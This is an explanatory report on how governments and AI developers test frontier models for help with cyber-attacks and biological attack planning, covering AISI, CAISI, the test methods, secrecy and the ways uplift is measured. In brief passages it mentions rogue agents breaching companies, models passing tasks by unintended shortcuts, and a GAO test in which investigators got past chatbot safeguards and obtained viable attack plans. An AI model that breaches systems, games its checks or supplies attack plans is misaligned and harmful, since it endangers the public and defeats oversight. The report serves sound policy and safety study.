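# Testing AI models for help with large-scale cyber-attacks and biological attack planning, and judging the current risk

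## What the tests are and who runs them

Governments and AI companies test the most advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, often before the public can use them. The two abilities that get the most attention are helping someone carry out a large-scale cyber-attack and helping someone plan a biological attack from start to finish. The worry in both cases is catastrophic misuse, in which a person or group deliberately uses a model to cause mass casualties or very large disruption. The best-known government testers are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also run their own tests and bring in outside specialists.

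### Misuse, accidents and models acting on their own

Misuse requires a person who intends harm. In an accident, nobody does, such as when a model gives a nurse the wrong dosage for a patient or an automated coding assistant deletes a company's database. A model can also cause harm by pursuing something its operators did not ask for or had forbidden.

The distinction between misuse and runaway agents became harder to maintain in 2026, because hacking skill matters for both. An agent is a model that acts through software tools over many steps, with little supervision. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities in August 2026, weeks after rogue agents had breached companies (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026). Such breaches are good evidence that some models can break into real systems, but much weaker evidence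 about what a criminal could get out of a public chatbot. No attacker was asking for help, and an agent inside a developer's own systems may run without the public product's safeguards.

AISI's 2024 research page already listed misuse (cyber, chemical and biological), autonomous capabilities, and the effectiveness of safeguards as separate areas of testing.

### Capability, available help and risk

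People who argue about test results often mean different things, because some are talking about capability, others about available help and others about risk. Capability is what a model can do when testers try to get its best performance, using good prompts, tools and plenty of computing time. Available help is what a user can get from the released product, after the developer has added safeguards (refusals, filters, monitoring and access rules). Risk depends on who might attempt an attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they would do.

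A model's test results are a long way from an estimate of real-world harm. Expected harm is roughly the number of attempts, times the chance that each succeeds, times the damage from a success. If, for example, ten groups each make one attempt in a decade, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, the expected number of successes is 0.01. A model that triples each group's chance raises that to 0.03. With a hundred groups, the same model raises it from 0.1 to 0.3, an increase ten times as large, even though its test scores are identical. Most tests measure only something about the chance of success. They do not measure how many people want to try, and a model might increase that number too by making an attack look feasible.

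Policy writers use the term "marginal risk" for the risk that a new model adds beyond what people can already do. Zhang (2026) points out that testers need a shared baseline to measure this, and that they often struggle to establish one. The paper, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, is a survey and proposal written as a master's project at Tsinghua University.

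Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, and a determined user can remove its safeguards. The developer cannot monitor or recall the copies, so there is almost no gap between what the model can do and the help users can get from it. With closed models the gap can be wide, and a headline about a test can mislead in either direction. A refusal shows what help is available, but not how much the model knows. If the model completed the task with its safeguards off, it has the capability, but a stranger with an ordinary account might get far less help.

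### AISI and CAISI

The British government set up AISI in late 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the institute tests leading systems before and after deployment and looks for weaknesses in their safeguards, and developers use its findings to fix those weaknesses. It works with government experts, including staff of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the defence science agencies. In December 2025 it published its first public overview of two years of testing, which covers autonomous behavior and human influence as well as misuse.

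The American body also dates from November 2023. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025. By October 2026 it had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The evaluations it published before that second change carry the name CAISI. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence, so "SI" in recent US documents means AI of any ability.

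According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, the center's official duties include leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons." It also evaluates foreign models and has the job of guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which fits a little awkwardly with safety testing.

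CAISI gets access to unreleased models through voluntary agreements. The first, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024. The trade publication MeriTalk reported that the center later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. On May 5, 2026, the center added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on models that were still unreleased. NIST did not break the figure down by company, model or subject, and outsiders can't tell from it how many of those models worried the testers.

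Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. If a model refuses every question about pathogens, testers cannot tell whether it could have answered them, and safeguards that work today may fail later. Testing without safeguards gives an estimate of the most help a user could get if every safeguard failed, provided the testers have brought out the model's full ability.

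The May agreements also allow testing in classified settings. Evaluators from across government can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies that CAISI convenes on AI and national security. A standards institute needs this help because the defense, energy and intelligence agencies hold much of the knowledge about what would make a real attack succeed, and some of it is secret.

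Running a capable model without its safeguards is itself hazardous. In October 2026, NIST, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and a center at the National Security Agency issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while organizations train and evaluate agents. The practices are especially for models that haven't yet been deployed and those with reduced safeguards, as gHale reported in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (2026).

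The American center is very small for the importance of its work. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a story by the Associated Press. One director lasted only days in April 2026. The next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has filled in since then. Two former officials said that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information about a plan to move three senior officials there because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The center's independence is less secure than its technical role might suggest. Critics fear that political staff could alter or mute findings, though others think that being closer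 to the president might bring the center more influence and money.

### The kinds of test

Question sets are the cheapest test. Testers put hundreds of questions to a model, and a program scores the answers. LAB-Bench, for example, has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on skills used in biology research, such as reading figures and reviewing literature. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions on practical laboratory know-how, written by virologists with doctorates. Testers can give the same questions to every new model and compare the scores. These sets measure whether a model knows things when somebody has already framed the problem and knows the answer. Real misuse would involve long exchanges, mistakes and second attempts, and Zhang considers the failure to capture these the main limit of automated tests.

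In automated agent tasks, the model gets tools and a goal, works through the steps, and passes or fails according to the outcome. Cybench, a collection of security exercises, is a common example. A pass means that the model did the task rather than just describing how to do it. But tasks that a program can check tend to be tidier than real work, and a model sometimes reaches the outcome by a shortcut the testers didn't intend. This problem is serious enough that CAISI devoted a research post to it.

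A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which testers let a model attempt a whole attack, from first entry to final objective. These tests provide the best evidence available on whether a model can combine separate skills into a campaign. How well the results apply to real targets depends on how the range was built, especially on whether anyone is defending it. Biology has no real equivalent, because nobody could safely or lawfully run a whole biological attack as an experiment. Biological tests therefore rely on substitutes for an attack, and their results are likely to be less firm than those of cyber tests.

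In expert red-teaming, specialists play the adversary. They test how well a model plans experiments, whether it can tell good ideas from poor ones, and how useful it would be as an assistant. Experts notice failures that a scoring program would miss. But the results depend heavily on which experts took part and what resources they had, and a specialist may get more out of a model than a beginner could.

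Human uplift trials come closest to answering the question that governments care about. Uplift is how much a model increases a person's chance of success, or quality of work, compared with a baseline such as internet search alone. Some participants get a model and others get only the baseline. A study that Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley published in March 2026 tested novices this way on biosecurity knowledge tasks. No other type of test measures people and model together. But trials are slow, and newer models can come out before the results do. That study used models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 before it was published. The results also might not hold for a different group of participants, a longer trial or harder tasks.

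David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show a system to be dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe." That seems slightly too strong, since a model's failure on easy questions despite a serious effort to help it succeed gives testers some reassurance. The risk is harder to judge once a model passes most of the existing tests, because passing does not prove that an attack would work, and testers can no longer cite failures as reassurance.

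Consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge," according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on draft guidance. The comment period closed in March 2026. NIST did not publish its draft guidance for uplift studies, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, until November 2026, and it is accepting comments until February 22, 2027.

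### Why much remains unpublished

There are good reasons for some of the secrecy. A detailed account of where a model helped with a biological task could help an attacker. Published questions leak into the training data of later models and are then no longer useful as tests. Unreleased models are commercial secrets, and testers who depend on developers to grant access voluntarily have to keep those secrets. Some testing is also classified.

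Keeping a list of pathogen questions secret protects the public, but it is harder to see how that reason justifies withholding other information, such as the start date of the federal testing framework. The American center stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems performed, though it still issues guidance on methods, and in August 2026 members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. The White House announced on August 3 that the federal testing framework was final, but did not disclose the document, the metrics or a start date, as Wang noted in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026). The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the records and received 132 pages with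 almost everything of substance blacked out, as Marcus showed in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026).

The published findings are a selection, and probably a skewed one, so a month with no published warning is not evidence that the testers found nothing. Two of the evaluations that CAISI published in 2026 were of Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Anyone can download those models, so CAISI didn't need the developers' permission to test them. Results on unreleased American models are more likely to reach the public through the developer's own documents, and the developer has a product to sell. Even an honest summary often omits details that readers need to check it: how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities, which version they tested, whether its safeguards were on, and what people could do without the model. Two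 results that seem contradictory may both be right if the tests differed in these ways.

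## Why cyber-attack and biological attack were chosen as targets

Governments put cyber-attack and biological attack near the top of their AI testing lists, even though catastrophic attacks of either kind would be rare with or without AI, while fraud, fake images and bad advice are everyday harms. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* briefly explains that the institute looked for risks with "the greatest potential for harm," areas where government has special expertise, and work that nobody else was already doing.

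Officials and researchers have made separate parts of the fuller argument for choosing these targets. The worst attacks of both kinds are very large. Few people have had the skill to attempt them, and AI models can supply some of that skill. Scientists and security staff need the same knowledge for legitimate work, so developers can't simply remove it from the models. Governments know things about attackers that AI companies don't. Testers can also measure a model's ability to help with attacks before a company releases it. The argument is sound in outline, but some parts apply much better to biological attacks than to cyber-attacks, and for other parts the reverse is true.

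### Scale and reversibility

Scale is a stronger reason for choosing biological attack than for choosing cyber-attack. A pathogen that spreads between people keeps doing damage after the attacker has finished, and *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024) warns that there may be little opportunity to stop such harm once it has begun. The World Health Organization estimated that the Covid-19 pandemic caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, which gives some idea of the worst case. Most biological attacks would do far less harm. The contaminated letters mailed in the United States in 2001, for example, killed five people. Pannu and colleagues therefore want testers to concentrate on abilities that could lead to pandemics in people, animals or plants. They argue that testing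 for every possible biological accident or crime would be impossibly broad and would hold back too much science.

Cyber-attacks have so far caused financial losses rather than deaths. A White House assessment put the damage from NotPetya, malicious software that spread around the world in 2017, at about $10 billion. An attack on a hospital or a power grid could kill people, and a 2023 discussion paper from the UK government noted that attackers already frequently target energy, transport, health care and finance. Cyber-attacks also do harm faster than an epidemic, sometimes within minutes rather than weeks, but the harm is usually easier to undo. Victims can often restore their systems from backups, and customers can install an update once a software company has fixed the flaw. Stolen secrets and wrecked machinery are exceptions. Governments included cyber-attack because they care about very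 large disruption as well as deaths, and might not have done so if they had considered deaths alone.

### Scarce expertise, and whether models supply it

The American biological weapons program in the Second World War employed about 4,500 people and the Japanese one roughly 3,000, according to *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. In the 1990s, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to develop biological weapons with fewer than two dozen technical members and a budget in the millions of dollars. CSIS treats this as evidence that the barriers have been falling for decades. That is probably right, but the comparison overstates the decline, because a cult doesn't have to supply an army and Aum's biological attacks failed. The failure is better evidence that money and willing members were not enough.

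Attackers need physical supplies as well as expertise. In *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* (2023), UK government officials judged that dependence on physical supply chains would "almost certainly" continue to hold back terrorists who wanted to use AI for sophisticated physical attacks. On the officials' scale, that means a probability of at least 95 percent. A model can't provide a laboratory, and a beginner may lack the tacit knowledge (practical know-how gained by doing) to follow its explanation of a technique.

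Cyber-attacks have no such physical stage. Basic expertise isn't especially scarce either, because plenty of criminals already attack computers for a living. They are short of the highest level of skill and of skilled people's time. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* gives two examples of serious cyber risk that match these shortages, attacks on critical national infrastructure and "the scaling of profitable cybercrime." A model that could do only a mediocre hacker's work would still be a serious problem if it could do that work ten thousand times over. In biology, by contrast, the main worry is that a model would let people who previously couldn't attempt an attack do so.

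When governments chose these targets, they were largely guessing about whether models could supply expertise. The AI Safety Institute (2024) published some early evidence. Working with the security firm Trail of Bits, it divided a cyber-attack into tasks and compared models' performance with that of experts. It concluded that a model might make a novice faster or more capable on a limited number of tasks. This conclusion rested on expert judgment, with no measurement of what novices could do alone. In biology, the institute put 101 microbiology questions to a set of models and found that accuracy had risen from about 5 percent in 2021 to 60 percent in 2023. Models could sometimes coach users and troubleshoot in ways that a web search could not, but they were wrong so often that they might leave a novice worse off. Pannu and colleagues reviewed two small studies of models from mid-2023, in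 which people playing attackers showed no statistically significant improvement in planning with a model compared with search engines.

Stronger evidence came in December 2025, when the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* put models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks at about 50 percent, up from under 9 percent in 2023. A model had also, for the first time, completed an expert-level task that can require ten years of experience. In biology and chemistry, models were outscoring researchers with doctorates on knowledge tests and helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they previously could not have done. The government cautioned that these results came from controlled tests and were not an assessment of real-world risk. Still, the 2023 guess turned out to be good in both fields.

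### The cost of withholding knowledge

A security team has to find the holes in its own network before an attacker does, and both need the same skill to find them. A developer that removed this skill from a model would deny it to both. AISI is therefore studying ways to give defenders better access than attackers get. It also builds collections of cyber prompts, sorted by whether an answer would do harm on balance, to help developers decide what their models should refuse. The 2023 discussion paper warned that defense might lag behind offense in the short term, because finding and repairing flaws automatically could require far more capable models than existed then. Such models now exist, so this reason for a lag has weakened.

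In biology, relatively few people need the most dangerous knowledge. Pannu and colleagues point out that scientists can do almost all biological research with minimal risk to society, and they want testers and regulators to use "a scalpel rather than an ax." A developer could make a model refuse a narrow set of questions and still let it help with vaccines, crops and diagnosis. Withholding dangerous knowledge is less dependable when anyone can download the model. One academic group left some sensitive data out of a genetics model's training, but other scientists undid this safeguard within weeks.

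### What governments know and what they can test

The AI Security Institute says that detailed work on paths to harm often requires highly sensitive information about those paths and the people who might take them. Researchers outside government may not have this information. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as quoted by ASIS International, also warns that researchers who study AI assistance with weapons, or publish their results, might inadvertently violate national security laws or weapons treaties. Governments probably have their largest advantage in biology, because few people outside government have ever worked on biological weapons. In contrast, private security firms investigate cyber-attacks every day, and AI companies can hire their staff. The main thing these firms lack is intelligence about hostile states.

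Testing before release matters most when a company can't withdraw the model afterwards, as with open weights, or when the harm would be irreversible. Testing is therefore more urgent for biology, but it is much easier for cyber. In a "capture the flag" exercise, a model has to find a marker that testers have hidden in a target computer system, and a program can check whether it succeeded. In biology, testers have to rely on substitute tasks, so AISI must also work with specialists to establish that success on a substitute is evidence of ability on the real task.

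Time is also limited. Under AISI's scheme, a light automated check takes one to two weeks, including the report. Full expert red-teaming, sometimes with a human uplift study, can take several weeks, and AISI intends to do it only when a model shows a large jump in capability or lighter tests produce worrying results.

### What the official documents list

The 2023 documents covered far more than these two dangers. The British assessment rated digital risks, including cyber-attacks, fraud and images of child sexual abuse, as the most likely and the most damaging up to 2025. The discussion paper's section on misuse covered disinformation as well as biology, chemistry and cyber, and it acknowledged that experts disagreed about how much AI would add to biological risk. The focus soon narrowed. At the Bletchley Park AI summit in November 2023, one roundtable discussed misuse, and the UK government's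 summary (2023) gives biosecurity and cybersecurity as its examples. By February 2024, AISI's misuse testing covered only cyber, chemical and biological capabilities.

The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), issued the same autumn, opens with a broad list of concerns that includes fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs, weakened competition and national security. Its definition of the models of most concern is narrower. CNAS (2023), a defense think tank, highlighted three dangers in that definition: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; powerful offensive cyber operations; and the evasion of human control. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

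Weapons and hacking remained targets for testing after the change of government. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has a section on testing for national security risks, which *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025) singles out for praise. The law firm Steptoe noted that the plan covers cyberattacks and adds explosives to the usual list of weapons. Under the plan, NIST also has to remove references to misinformation from its guidance on AI risk, although, as CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, pointed out, the guidance didn't specifically mention misinformation.

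When Britain renamed AISI in February 2025, the institute's emphasis changed more than its testing. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* named chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and ruled out work on bias or freedom of speech. In the same announcement, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that the institute's work "won't change." Ten days later, a minister told Parliament that risks might also come "from the models themselves" (Parallel Parliament, 2025), and the six areas of the research agenda published in May still included autonomous systems and human influence. The main addition was a team on criminal misuse, working with the Home Office.

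Companies can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to assess four "systemic risks," the widest list of those compared here.

| Document | Cyber | Biological and chemical | Nuclear and radiological | Manipulation | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK government discussion paper, 2023 | Yes | Yes | No | As disinformation | Yes |
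| Biden administration order, 2023 (definition) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI Security Institute agenda, May 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| US AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | As a research topic |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Nuclear weapons are the most striking omission from the British lists, and the House Science Committee (2026) doesn't name them among CAISI's duties either. The worst nuclear attack would be enormous, but lack of knowledge isn't the main obstacle to building a bomb, and a chatbot can't supply the fuel. CSIS notes that Iraq under Saddam Hussein spent around $10 billion on a nuclear program and failed. Chemical weapons usually appear beside biological ones because they involve many of the same specialists and laboratory obstacles. Their worst case is smaller because chemicals don't multiply and spread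 from person to person.

Manipulation is awkward for a government to test because the harm is spread thinly over many people, and officials who measure it can soon end up judging political speech. Loss of control doesn't need an attacker, so the argument about scarce expertise barely applies to it. The US government's emphasis has since moved further toward hacking. Under an executive order of June 2026, officials use a model's cyber capabilities to decide whether it counts as "covered", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

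### Objections to the choice

People feared engineered plagues and hackers long before chatbots existed, and officials may simply have carried those fears over to AI. This suspicion has some support, because governments chose these targets before they had much evidence. AI executives also raised the alarm. In 2023 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that models might be able to help people develop biological weapons within two to three years.

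The risks officials left out are also suggestive. The British assessment of 2023 excluded military risks. After the renaming, the AI Now Institute, a research group that often criticizes the industry, argued that using frontier models in defense itself threatens national security, because the models have cyber vulnerabilities. Governments have an obvious reason to pay less attention to risks they create. UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025) reported that the fact-checking charity Full Fact also objected to AISI's narrower remit.

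Fears of cyber-attack and biological attack can still be correct even though they are familiar. If AISI had chosen its targets by salience, nuclear weapons would be near the top of its list, but they aren't on it. British officials also included biological attack even though they judged that physical obstacles would hold terrorists back. They seem to have chosen it because the worst case would be so severe, not because they thought it likely.

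Testers may also have chosen cyber-attack because they knew how to test it, but this is hard to argue for biological attack, where they have trouble finding safe substitutes for the real tasks. AISI more or less admitted in 2024 that it considered what it could test, when it said that its initial scope covered significant and plausible risks for which it could build the expertise or find a partner who had it. Everyday crime would have been easier to test than either cyber-attack or biological attack. AISI can send a model many requests for help with crimes such as embezzlement and have another model grade each reply as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal, yet it didn't set up its criminal misuse team until 2025.

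Ease of testing has probably had more influence on what gets tested within each field. When Pannu and colleagues wrote in 2024, researchers had published a few biosecurity studies of chatbots, but no outside group had published a study of the specialized models that design proteins or genetic sequences.

The argument that smaller, conventional attacks are much more likely is harder to answer. In November 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, provided new evidence for it. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that investigators covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. They randomly assigned each platform to one of two scenarios, a homemade bomb or a physical attack on the electrical grid, and ran the experiment once per platform, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test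 despite safeguards* (2026). The investigators met some resistance from all four products but overcame it every time, and got a plan from each in under 12 hours. After research, surveillance and interviews with experts, GAO judged the plans viable and concluded that misuse of the technology is a growing risk to the country. It did not disclose which platform produced which result.

One run per platform is too few to rank the companies or estimate how often each one's safeguards fail, and Anthropic disputed the comparison between models. The four runs are more informative together, because investigators who succeeded only half the time would succeed in all four only about one time in sixteen. These investigators were persistent, though. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) relayed one company's breakdown of more than 300 GAO prompts. A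 third drew benign answers, a third refusals and a third redirections toward something less harmful, but the investigators still got what they wanted. All four companies said they had improved their products since the test.

The evidence of uplift is weaker. Every run used AI, so GAO had no comparison with people working from internet searches alone. GAO says the information wasn't new and that the platforms helped by assembling it in hours rather than weeks or months. That speed would be a real advantage to an attacker, but it is different from supplying expertise the attacker couldn't otherwise get. The test included no biological or cyber requests, so it doesn't show how the products would have handled them.

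Even if conventional attacks are far more likely, they may not do more harm in total. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI help leads to ten extra conventional attacks in a decade, each killing 20 people, and also adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a pandemic that kills a million. The conventional attacks would kill 200 people, while the expected toll from the pandemic would be 1,000. If the added chance of a pandemic were instead one in ten thousand, its expected toll would be only 100, and the conventional attacks would be worse. Nobody can estimate the probability precisely enough to know which figure is closer.

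A better reason to prioritize larger attacks is that society can learn from smaller ones. After one or two, the police and developers can see what went wrong and respond, whereas society might not recover from the first engineered pandemic. This doesn't justify leaving out conventional attacks, because testing for them is practical. Each of GAO's runs produced its plan in less than 12 hours, so even with the expert checks afterward, governments could repeat the exercise on new models far more cheaply than they could run a human uplift trial in a laboratory.

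## What counts as help, and with how much of an attack

GAO's test lacked a comparison with people working without AI, but that comparison is only one part of the question. Whether a model can help someone carry out an attack depends on five things: who gets the help, what that person could have done without the model, which stages of the attack the help covers, how big the improvement is, and how much harm the attack would do. A tester can change the answer from yes to no by changing any one of these, with the same model and sometimes with the same data.

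### Four answers from one experiment

In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights had more than 500 people plan a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attack. The study tested an AI model that had not yet been released and that the paper does not name. Some participants had only a search engine, some had the model from the start, and others planned for a day with the search engine, then revised their plans with the model. Specialists graded the plans, which were never carried out, without knowing who had used AI.

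The paper sets several criteria for help, and they give different answers.

| Domain | Expert-level instruction (bar: 10%) | Estimated chance of delivering the weapon | Bar for delivery | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | 11% | 55% | No |
| Biological | 19% | 7% | 26% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | 23% | 7% | Yes |
| Nuclear (delivering smuggled material) | 26% | 8% | 17% | No |

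The model helped in all four domains if help means expert-level instruction, but in only one if it means "material uplift". Material uplift required a statistically significant gain of at least a tenth of the grading scale, both for people who planned from scratch with the model and for people who used it to revise existing plans. This rule is demanding because a model that was excellent at improving plans but useless at starting them would fail it, even though some attackers would already have a plan. In the chemical domain, the model improved the operational side of existing plans but still did not meet the standard for material uplift.

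The team set the threshold for expert-level instruction at 10 percent, a judgment it made after talking to its specialists. Biology would have failed at 20 percent. The criterion for technical instruction was very easy to meet. A conversation counted if the model's replies contained a word such as "steps" and a word such as "gram", so ordinary text such as a bread recipe would also qualify. At least 96 percent of the plans in every domain passed.

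Gupta and colleagues set the bars for the delivery criterion from the share of real plots that had reached the point of using a weapon, which was about 55 percent for chemical plots but only 7 percent for radiological ones. The radiological plans passed with 23 percent and the chemical plans failed with 11 percent, but both results would have reversed if the bars had been swapped. The radiological bar is also based on only three cases out of 42. And because the criterion doesn't compare the plans with those of people who lacked the model, it measures how good the plans were, not how much the model improved them.

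After the experiment, the developer added training and filters for the radiological domain, and the results of a retest were below the thresholds. The paper set its rules in advance and published them, which deserves credit.

### Uplift as a difference and as a ratio

Suppose a person's chance of success is *p*₀ with the baseline tools and *p*₁ with the model. Testers can express uplift in two ways:

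- Difference: *p*₁ − *p*₀
- Ratio: *p*₁ / *p*₀

If a model raises the chance of success from 5 to 10 percent or from 50 to 55 percent, the increase is five percentage points either way, but a headline could truthfully describe the first as doubling the chance and the second only as raising it by a tenth.

The difference between success rates with and without the model is better than their ratio for estimating harm, as long as the number of attempts stays the same. A rise of five percentage points means five more successes per hundred attempts, whatever the starting rate. But the ratio measured in a test can be a better guide to the real world. Suppose a test finds a rise from 20 to 40 percent, and a real attacker would also have to get past an obstacle that stops 99 people in 100, with or without AI. The real chances are then 0.2 and 0.4 percent, so the difference shrinks from 20 points to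 0.2 while the ratio is still 2. The ratio stays the same only if the model doesn't help with the obstacle, and testers often don't know whether it would.

Ratios can look large when the baseline is tiny. If an attacker's chance of success rises from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand, the increase is tenfold, but the attacker still has almost no chance. A high baseline also limits the ratio, since a 50 percent success rate can at most double. The fourfold gain in accuracy in the novice trial by Scale AI and its partners was possible only because the people without models scored 25 percent or less.

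Amazon's rule of a tenth of the scale applies to the difference between scores, not their ratio. This seems reasonable for a grade from 0 to 10, where a tenth is one full point, but it is too coarse for the estimated chance of mass casualties. In the historical record that Gupta and colleagues use, about 3 percent of chemical plots caused a hundred or more casualties. A model that raised this chance from 3 to 9 percent would triple it, but the gain would not be material under Amazon's rule. Anthropic reported its 2025 trials as ratios, 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4, which cannot be converted into Amazon's terms without the baseline scores.

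### Who gets the help

Few testers use "novice" to mean somebody who knows nothing. Amazon's participants needed at least one college course in a relevant science, except in the nuclear domain, and could not have finished a degree in it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is concerned with people who have "basic technical backgrounds," such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. A biology graduate therefore fits Anthropic's description but would have been ineligible for the biological part of Amazon's study.

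Gupta and colleagues defend their limits by arguing that a complete beginner couldn't act on a model's guidance, while a trained person could already plan an attack without it. The first reason is plausible for now. The second assumes that a model wouldn't help a trained person, which testers ought to measure, because an expert who can already make a known weapon might use a model to make a worse one.

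Giving novices a basic ability increases the number of people who could attempt an attack, while giving experts a new one increases the damage that the most capable attackers could do. A model that explains standard techniques well might help a student a great deal and a professor not at all, so a trial on students can't show how much a professor would gain. Both Anthropic and OpenAI therefore have separate thresholds for these two dangers.

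Anthropic's threshold for new weapons covers a model that could replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists ("e.g., hundreds") whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. A well-resourced team might be, for example, a program with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from top universities. This description is unusually clear but very hard to test, because nobody is going to recruit hundreds of such teams, as Amazon could with students, and randomly give half of them a model.

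Most developers are less specific. Zhang collected the descriptions of attackers in twelve developers' safety policies as they stood in April 2026. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia described no attacker at all. Several others used labels such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining them. Magic, a small developer, had given the most concrete description, of an attacker at the level of a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing.

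Zhang proposes that testers describe an attacker by six attributes before they start: skill with AI models, knowledge of the field, organization, equipment and facilities, money, and time. Each has four or five levels. Money, for instance, ranges from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and time from less than a day to more than six months. Combining the levels gives 12,500 possible profiles. Many are implausible and nobody could test them all, but the number gives some idea of how vague a phrase like "well-resourced" is. The scheme covers only what attackers can do, so it can't help estimate how many people want to attack.

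Even in a fully automated test, the result can depend on what kind of attacker the tester assumes. Suppose a model completes a hacking task in 2 percent of independent tries. It has about a 10 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five tries and an 87 percent chance in a hundred. A tester would report 10 percent and call the model weak if they assumed a poor, hurried attacker, but would report 87 percent for a patient one. The higher figure matters only if the attacker can tell which try worked, which is usually easy in hacking but can be slow and expensive in biology.

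### What the person could do without the model

Developers don't agree on the baseline either. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. The baseline in Anthropic's threshold for new weapons is the best AI models of 2023. Amazon gave its comparison groups an ordinary search engine.

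Suppose, as an invented example, that a novice's chance of completing some stage of an attack is 5 percent with the tools of 2021, 12 percent with the best models of 2023 and 14 percent with whatever is free today. If a new model raises it to 16 percent, the uplift is 11, 4 or 2 points, depending on the baseline. Under a ten-point rule, the model would cause concern only when compared with the tools of 2021.

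A baseline that moves with the market can also hide a large total increase in risk. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows the company to consider what other public models can do, and states that if they are similarly capable and have few safeguards, the risk that Google's own release adds "is likely low." That is correct for a single release. But if five companies in turn each release a model that raises a novice's chance of success by three percentage points over the one before, the total increase is 15 points, even though no single release added much. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry.

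A fixed baseline detects this gradual increase, but every decent model will eventually exceed it, including models that add nothing to what people already have. Testers probably need both a fixed baseline, to gauge how much more dangerous the world has become since 2021 or 2023, and a current one, to gauge what would change if a company held back this particular model.

Amazon's experiment was careful, but its baseline was slightly off. It compared each revised plan with the same person's plan from the first day. The people revising had both the model and four more hours to work. No group came back for a second day without the model, so some of the measured gain may have come from the extra time.

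### Which stages: the meaning of "end-to-end"

Help is end-to-end if it covers every stage of an attack, from the first decision to the intended harm, and each stage has to use what the previous stage actually produced. Testers also need to say whether they mean that a person completes every stage with the model's assistance or that the model does everything itself. Anthropic uses the term in the first sense, for a team that designs and deploys a new weapon with a model's help. OpenAI uses it in the second sense in its second tier of cyber risk, which includes "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets."

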